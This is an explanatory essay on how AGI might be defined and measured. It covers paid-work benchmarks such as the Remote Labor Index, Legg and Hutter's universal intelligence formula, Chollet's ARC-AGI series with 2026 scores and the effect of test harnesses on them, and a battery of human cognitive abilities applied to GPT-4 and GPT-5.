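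Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen considerably. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, less than eight months after the first results. (The Decoder gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%.) The agents also had better supporting software than before, so the models may not account for the whole increase.

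A newer benchmark of professional workflows shows that the scoring rule matters as much as the sample. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1%. The score presumably gives credit for partly finished work. Depending on which figure they cite, people could claim that Astra can do most of the work or that it fails most of the tasks.

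Weighting projects by price makes the results harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", the total that human freelancers charged for the projects an AI completed. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% of projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's $858. With so few successes, the difference may be due to luck. Still, the ranking depends on whether one counts projects or dollars, and a client's budget is a poor measure of the ability a project requires.

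### How capability and output come apart

A new technology can take decades to change an economy even when it works. Patwardhan and colleagues give electricity and computers as examples, and point out that regulations, habits and procedures had to change before people could make full use of them. They measure capability directly because statistics on adoption and growth arrive too late to show what AI models can already do.

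The delay between capability and economic output can begin within a single occupation. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Besides writing code, someone has to decide what to build, review the code and fix whatever breaks. If those steps take as long as before, much faster coding leads to only a few more releases. Downloads also depend on whether users want the software.

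Figures on software releases and coding activity don't measure how capable the AI is. Releases alone would understate its effect on coding, and coding activity might include a lot of code that nobody needed. Two firms could give their staff the same model and get different results because one of them reviews code faster.

New technology can also change how work is done, which makes comparisons with human workers less useful. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that human-level ability may therefore be irrelevant to predicting how useful an AI system will be. For instance, a warehouse that can rearrange its shelves may not need a robot that can find a box on a crowded shelf.

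Revenue is an even less direct measure of capability. Anthropic's annual run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose by a few points. Dividing one increase by the other does not show that revenue grew a hundred times as fast as capability.

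The ratio between two scores on Epoch's index is meaningless because zero on the index doesn't mean zero capability. Suppose a score rose from 150 to 156, an increase of 4%. Epoch could subtract 140 from every score without changing the order of the models or the gaps between them, and the same improvement would then be from 10 to 16, an increase of 60%. Similarly, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%. Revenue does have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that Anthropic's run rate grew more than fivefold, but there is no comparable figure for capability.

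The size of a revenue increase is weak evidence of how much a system's capability has improved. A small improvement can increase revenue substantially if it makes a product reliable enough to use. Revenue can also grow because a company hires more sales staff or obtains more computers to serve its customers. Anyone measuring capability has to distinguish between these explanations, although an investor may not need to.

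Losses are just as hard to interpret. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop, run by an AI system on its own, that lost $62,000 in its first four months. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily, which suggests poor judgement. The loss itself is weaker evidence, since many new shops with human managers also lose money.

The simplest objection to defining AGI by earnings is that a product can be very profitable without being generally intelligent. The iPhone has earned Apple well over $100 billion, and nobody considers it a general intelligence. Limiting the definition to AI systems wouldn't help much, because a narrow system that chose advertisements well enough could also earn $100 billion. High profits aren't necessary for AGI either, since a system with every human mental ability would earn nothing if its developer never released it.

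*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to separate capability from economic output. Its test battery, which draws on the psychology of human abilities, is meant to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". An economy combines the skills of surgeons, tax lawyers, animators and millions of other specialists. A well-educated adult has only a small part of those skills and would fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index without training, but we don't conclude that such a person lacks general intelligence. A system could likewise have the mental abilities of an educated adult and still fall well short of OpenAI's charter definition.

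### What samples of paid work can add

Some people would still make work central to the definition. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, the blogger amistrongeryet writes that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job", rather than whether it can think.

There is a good case for this view. Academic test questions tend to be short and tidy, with one right answer. Paid work requires people to combine several skills over hours or days, notice their own mistakes and produce something another person can use. The people who commission it do so because they need the result, not to make AI look good or bad, so researchers who sample their projects have less room to choose tasks that suit a theory.

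Mazeika and colleagues also argue that an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have enough general ability to do new jobs as they appeared, if it did the work "without overfitting", meaning without having merely learned the particular tasks in the test. They contrast this with a calculator, which could replace people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do their next jobs.

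This argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on the condition about overfitting, since developers can train a system on the kinds of project they expect in the test. The claim also concerns *all* remote work, and no benchmark comes close to covering all of it. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out tutoring, project management and any other work that involves dealing with a client or team.

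Paid work is also an unrepresentative sample of human mental abilities. Comforting a friend, learning a language for pleasure and working out why a child is upset all take mental ability but are mostly unpaid. GDPval narrows the sample further by selecting occupations by total wages, so a change in pay could change which occupations it includes.

The benchmarks also lose some of the realism that makes paid work attractive as a test, because graders need tasks with a clear beginning and end. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go with greater practical usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for even high scores to show that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

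These are reasons not to define AGI by samples of paid work, but the samples are useful for checking a definition based on mental abilities. Suppose a system matches educated adults on tests of reasoning, memory and learning. If those tests measure what they are supposed to, the system should also be able to learn and finish many of the projects those adults could learn to do. If it kept failing, researchers would have reason to doubt the tests, or at least to look for an ability the tests had missed.

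They would first have to find out why it failed. In the Remote Labor Index's first round, evaluators found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the AI deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7% and poor quality in 45.6%, with some overlap. A corrupted file may only mean that the agent had the wrong software. Mazeika and colleagues trace many other failures to weak mental skills, such as an inability to check a building design or a game visually. On GDPval, telling GPT-5 to check its work more carefully raised its results by about five percentage points, so part of its shortfall came from the testers' setup.

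When a system succeeds, testers should report how much training it had on similar projects. The human comparison should include people who are still learning the job as well as veterans with 14 years of experience, because a definition that includes learning has to allow for people who haven't learned the job yet. Testers could also publish each project's price, as long as they don't use it to weight the score.

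## Formal definitions based on reward and on learning efficiency

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence mathematically, so that a score wouldn't depend on wages, school exams or other human institutions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it by the reward a system can collect across every environment a computer could simulate, but nobody can calculate an exact score under this definition. François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and turned this idea into a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. The best score on the newest, ARC-AGI-3, rose from 0.50% to nearly full marks between March and September 2026.

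### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They defined each part of that phrase mathematically so that the definition could apply equally to a person, a dog or a chess computer.

In their framework, an agent (whoever or whatever is taking the test) and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. The best strategy with fair coins is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player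 will eventually notice and may change strategy.

The reward also shows the agent its goal. Legg and Hutter needed such a signal because a tester can't explain a task in words to a dog, or to most computer programs. They acknowledge that, as in animal research, a low score may mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

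Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total can't exceed 1. The symbol Σ means we add up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate. The sum, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight given to each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because a program usually has to contain the whole string to print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight,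 so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. People who write intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, which suggests that they consider a preference for simple patterns part of intelligence. Agents with this preference will do better on average when simple environments have more weight.

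The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does the chess computer Deep Blue, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in the rest. A basic program that records which actions have brought reward would beat Deep Blue, because it can do something useful in most environments. Programs that look further back or plan ahead do better still. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suspect that we might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

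### Why the score is hard to use

A small example shows several problems with the measure. Suppose there are only three environments, with description lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two agents collect the following rewards.

| Environment | Description length (K) | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
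| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A's score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, which comes to 0.253. Agent B's is 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32, which is also 0.253.

Most people would call B more general. It earns at least half the possible reward in every environment, while A does well in one and badly in the others. A plain average would be 0.40 for A and 0.73 for B. The formula's scores don't show this difference because the one environment A does well in is also the simplest. Deep Blue, also a specialist, scores low only because chess takes a fairly long program to describe.

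The weights differ far more between realistic tasks. If one environment's description is 100 bits longer than another's, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, its weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller. Nearly every task people want an AI system to do takes much more than 100 bits to describe, so success at any one of them would barely change the score.

The description lengths depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs in the definition. A program may be longer on one machine than on another, just as a program that takes one line in one programming language may take ten in another. If a different reference machine swapped the first two description lengths, making them 3 bits and 2 bits, Agent A's score would fall to 0.166 and B's would rise to 0.291. B would then be well ahead, although neither agent had changed.

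Legg and Hutter expected the choice of machine to matter little. Any of these machines can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to every description. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the intelligence score can still depend heavily on the machine. K appears in the exponent of an environment's weight, so an extra 10 bits can cut that weight to about a thousandth.

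They imagine an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short description that it accounts for nearly all of the score. If AIXI would take the unrewarded action, it scores near the bottom, despite supposedly being the perfect agent. A related construction cuts off all reward as soon as an agent departs from some chosen pattern of behaviour. It can bring any program close to the top score, including one that does nothing.

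These reference machines are contrived, and nobody would propose one for a real test, but in the example above an ordinary change of machine was enough to separate two tied agents. Leike and Hutter report the failure of a serious attempt to find a "natural" machine that everyone could agree on. Requiring short translations to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is subjective.

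Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate the score. The description lengths in the example are assumed. We can find a short program that describes an environment, but to prove that it is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so a tester could try only a sample of environments.

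Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. No set of checks can confirm that a sequence meets this definition, but if mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test has the same weakness. But the comparison doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system qualifies as AGI, so universal intelligence is not an operational definition.

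*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. A tester choosing what to measure may have good reasons to care more about a complicated environment, such as a hospital, than about a simple one, even if preferring simple explanations is a good habit for an agent that doesn't know what kind of environment it is in.

### Attempts at a usable version

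In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a version that testers could run. Their "anytime" test, as AGI Society describes it, generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of very different speeds and levels of ability. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a related measure that is computable because it takes running time into account. The environments get harder as the agent succeeds. The tester can stop at any time and have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

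The following year, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a test based on this proposal to people and to a simple learning program, and the two got similar scores. The trial showed that the test was practical to run, but its simple environments evidently missed most of human intelligence, since the program could do almost nothing else that people can do.

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues addressed the problem of breadth by reporting two numbers for each system instead of one. They plot how often the system succeeds at tasks of increasing difficulty. Its *capability* is the area under that curve, and its *generality* depends on how steeply the curve falls.

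For example, suppose a test has four levels of difficulty with ten tasks each. One system solves all the tasks in the two easier levels and none in the harder ones. Another solves five tasks at every level. Both solve 20 tasks, so they have the same capability, but the first is fully general up to the second level, while the other fails at some of the easiest tasks and solves some of the hardest.

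The method needs a scale of difficulty, but the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines. A calculator can easily multiply two 12-digit numbers, which is difficult for a person. If testers base the scale on how many people solve each task, a machine's abilities may look uneven partly because the order of difficulty is different for machines. The measure therefore describes generality relative to a chosen scale, and testers would have to justify that choice.

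### Intelligence as efficient learning

Universal intelligence measures how much reward an agent collects, regardless of how the agent became good at collecting it. Leike and Hutter point out that if rewards far in the future count for little, a program could score nearly as well as AIXI by storing a list of AIXI's early moves, without working anything out itself.

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task doesn't show that a system is intelligent, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, relative to its prior knowledge and the experience it needs. The definition also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from those the system has met before.

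For example, two students might reach the same standard in Spanish, but one took 100 hours and had never studied a related language, while the other took 500 hours and already spoke Portuguese. They would get the same mark in an exam. By Chollet's definition, the first student showed more intelligence, at least in this subject, because she reached that standard with less experience and less prior knowledge.

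Such a comparison is much harder to make between a person and a machine. A language model's experience includes a large part of the internet, while a person has read far less but starts life with a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. It isn't obvious how to measure these on one scale. Chollet's formal version measures knowledge and experience by the lengths of programs, so it can't be calculated exactly either. In practice, he tried to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly equal by choosing the test tasks carefully.

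Michael Timothy Bennett's definition also centres on learning. In a 2025 overview of the field, he treats intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Scientists have to decide what to investigate, form hypotheses and act to test them, so this description covers more than learning from examples chosen by someone else. It is also broader than Demis Hassabis's Einstein test, which requires one particular discovery. But Bennett doesn't say which discoveries would be enough or how quickly a system must make them, so someone would have to devise a test before his description could be applied.

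### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet released the first ARC-AGI benchmark with his 2019 paper. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares by 30, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The design follows Chollet's definition closely. The tasks rely only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so extra learning should give no advantage. Each task has only a few examples, which limits experience, and no two tasks use the same rule, which should prevent memorising the answers.

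For several years the benchmark was very hard for machines. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through huge numbers of possible programs. The best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%, from systems that kept training during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The designers tested its tasks on more than 400 untrained people to confirm that people could solve every one. The winning team in that year's competition scored 24%.

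ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now close to saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the tests can hardly distinguish between them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Higher scores don't necessarily mean that models have become more efficient learners. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Little in the private test would then be new to the model. There is some evidence that models had seen a lot of ARC material. While solving a puzzle given as a grid of numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC uses for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This doesn't show that it had seen the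 answers. But if models have had a lot of relevant practice before the test, we can no longer use a high score to judge how little experience they need.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, depending on the game. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games test for something closer to Bennett's artificial scientist than the puzzles did, because the player has to gather its own evidence.

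Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran random moves for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for tests that the organisers run, and 55 private games for competitions.

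The human comparison comes from about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers didn't select participants for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished independently. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

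For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system loses no credit unless it needs more actions than this, in which case it keeps a share equal to the baseline divided by its own number of actions, squared. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system that takes 80 actions when the baseline is 40 keeps (40/80)², or 25%, of the credit. If it takes 400 actions, it keeps 1%. Later levels also carry more weight. If the weights were the level numbers, a system that completed only the first of six levels could earn at most 1/21 of the credit for that game, or about 5%. A score below 1% can therefore include some completed levels.

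Only moves in the game count as actions, so however long a system reasons between moves, the reasoning does not lower its score. Counting only moves makes it possible to compare people and machines despite their very different hardware, and it penalises systems that try everything until something works. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning.

That is only partly right. The number of actions measures how much experience of this game a player needed, but not earlier practice on similar games, which Chollet's definition would count. A model trained on a million grid games, like an experienced video gamer, might need few moves in a new one without being an especially efficient learner.

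The score also leaves out the cost of computing. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the run covered all 55. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, mostly for their time. It estimates that the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

There is also some doubt about which ability limits the scores. The designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. If so, some systems that could plan well enough may do badly because they can't make out what is on the screen.

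### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Opus 5 was the first of these models whose ARC-AGI-3 score might partly reflect training on similar tasks, a concern that had already come up with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was in a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and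 Fable 5. If its gain on ARC-AGI-3 had come entirely from better general learning, we would expect a clearer lead on Witness as well.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. By 22 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Comparing these later scores with 62.7% would be a mistake, because the list gives one score per model without naming the harness, and its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches Astra's result with OpenAI's memory features.

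ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap, but success on the earlier puzzles doesn't guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3's games.

### Why the two harnesses give different scores

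During a game, the software sends the model a long series of requests. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra with both setups, at six reasoning-effort settings.

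| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than it did without the adapter at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

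OpenAI had already argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

Astra is a large improvement on Sol, but the most popular comparison exaggerated it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had published that comparison itself, notes that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. If the memory features also tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, Sol might have scored about 23% there.

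Which harness is better depends on the purpose. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing different companies' models. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But the standard harness is a strange way to compare a model with a person, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and would probably do worse if they had to rely on written notes after every move. The adapter seems fairer for that comparison, as long as the result is attributed to Astra together with OpenAI's memory software.

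In a third setup, a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. It built tools for particular games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines AGI as a system's ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra met the efficiency standard within the games, averaging about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even in games the systems could solve. It found instead that once the leading models understand how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as people.

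The evidence falls short on the other half of the definition, "any skill a human can". All the games share one format, with fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action always has the same effect in the same situation. Learning to calm an angry customer or run a laboratory is different because people respond unpredictably and there may be no clear sign of success. ARC Prize cites the games' narrow scope as a reason not to call Astra AGI.

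ARC Prize regards the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and replaces each benchmark when AI systems catch up. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Replacing a test is reasonable if the systems that pass it still have obvious weaknesses, though a critic could object that this raises the standard after every success. Chollet's criterion also has no clear end point. If designers fail to find a suitable task for a year, AI may have caught up, or they may not have looked in the right place.

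The next benchmark may not follow that rule. ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations. Few ordinary people would find such tasks easy, so ARC Prize would need a different kind of human comparison from the one it used for ARC-AGI-3.

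## Testing machines with a battery of human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of learning in one kind of game. Psychologists test people more broadly with a battery, a set of short tests that each measure a different mental ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human testing. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. In October 2025 they turned a leading theory of human abilities into a test for machines.

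### How psychologists mapped mental abilities

The theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers derived it from more than a century of test results using a statistical method called factor analysis.

Factor analysis groups tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose people who know many words also tend to know a lot of history, and people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be good at repeating one backwards. If the link within each pair is stronger than the links between the pairs, two factors, acquired knowledge and working memory, can describe most of the differences in people's scores. A weaker link between the two factors may suggest that something more general affects both.

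Researchers repeated this with many collections of tests, and Carroll surveyed their studies in a 1993 book. CHC theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction (working out a rule from examples) under each broad one. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time came to follow this design, explicitly or implicitly, in the late 1990s and 2000s.

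### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the breadth of a system's abilities, and proficiency is how good it is at each. They chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and count a score of 100% as AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

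| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
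| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently and facts accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The paper also gives GPT-5's total as 58%. Its summary table lists five points for the model's working memory, but the detailed scores for that ability add up to four.

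GPT-5 ran in "Auto" mode for these tests. The mode matters because the speed tests count thinking time, so a model that thinks longer may gain points for reasoning but lose them for speed. A tester who switched modes between tests could produce a total score that no single mode achieves.

### Remembering something two days later

To test long-term memory storage, the tester presents material in one session and asks about it in another, with external tools such as internet search turned off. Four of the ten points are for associative memory, three for meaningful memory and three for verbatim memory.

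Two of the associative points are for linking different kinds of material, such as faces and names. Another is for applying, without a reminder, something a user said earlier. For example, if a user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155, and a week later asks for her body mass index, the system should use the new weight. The last is for learning a procedure, such as an invented cipher, and using it when someone mentions its name.

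The meaningful-memory and verbatim-memory tasks are worth one point each. The meaningful-memory tasks require the system to recall the gist of a 3,000-word story, the gist of a film, and what it discussed with a user and in what order. The verbatim tasks require exact recall of a short text such as a phone number, a set of 10 to 20 words, and the layout of a diagram.

GPT-5 scored zero on every part. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that developers freeze a model once its training ends, so it can't learn anything lasting from the people who use it and starts afresh with every session. (Khoja is one of the authors of the definition.)

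The zero is plausible, but another tester would have trouble reproducing the procedure exactly. Most of the questions come after "48 hours' worth of experiences". For a person, that means two days of ordinary life, but a model that nobody uses for two days has had no experiences. The tester therefore has to decide how much other material to give the system in between, which affects the test's difficulty. Only the word-set task has a numerical pass mark, 90%. Many educated adults would probably fail to recall 18 words out of 20 after two days, and the appendix gives no human results for comparison.

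### Reasoning about something new

The requirements for on-the-spot reasoning are more precise.

| Part | Points | Requirement | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Up to 2 points for pattern puzzles described in words and 2 for the same kind of puzzle in pictures | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | At least 87.5% and 85.4% on two sets of questions about what other people know or believe | 2 |
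| Planning | 1 | At least 90% on two sets of planning problems | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test | 0 |

The induction puzzles are Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which piece completes a pattern of shapes. In each format, a system earns one point for reaching the median human score and two for reaching the 90th percentile. In the card-sorting test, the player learns only whether each choice was right or wrong. The sorting rule changes without warning, and the player has to notice and find the new one.

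GPT-5 may have missed two induction points mainly because it had trouble interpreting images, rather than reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's puzzles shown as pictures. When given text descriptions of the same puzzles, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. That would fit GPT-5's full marks on the verbal version and zero on the visual one. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when the puzzles were enlarged without changing their logic.

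A system with poor vision therefore loses points in reasoning, working memory and speed as well as visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another. But someone who sees only the ten scores could mistake one weakness for four, and later mistake an improvement in vision for four separate improvements.

### Why the battery has no fixed set of questions

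The battery specifies tasks, such as working out what another person knows, and leaves testers to choose the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues give two main reasons. A fixed dataset usually covers only part of the ability it is supposed to measure, so a system can do well on it without being able to do the task. Specifying tasks also lets testers use the best questions available at the time. The answers to some questions also change, such as who the president of the United States is.

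The datasets in the appendices therefore aren't enough to determine every score. A system that gets 86% on LogiQA earns the deduction points only if further checks show that it hasn't memorised the answers and can handle reworded questions. The two theory-of-mind results are necessary but not sufficient, so the tester still has to judge whether the system can do the task in general.

In principle, anyone can administer the battery. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals, and they let readers decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. This makes the battery easy to criticise and improve, but it falls short of an operational definition, which should lead two strangers to the same answer. It could come closer if several people graded the same model independently and published the questions, the answers and their disagreements.

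The two sets of Raven's puzzles used to test induction are private, so an outsider who wants to check GPT-5's score has to find other puzzles.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using one strong ability to make up for a weak one. Their main example is relying on a long context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. A developer can fill it with an entire codebase or a long history of conversations, and the model will seem to remember them. But the model has to process all that text again whenever it needs it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

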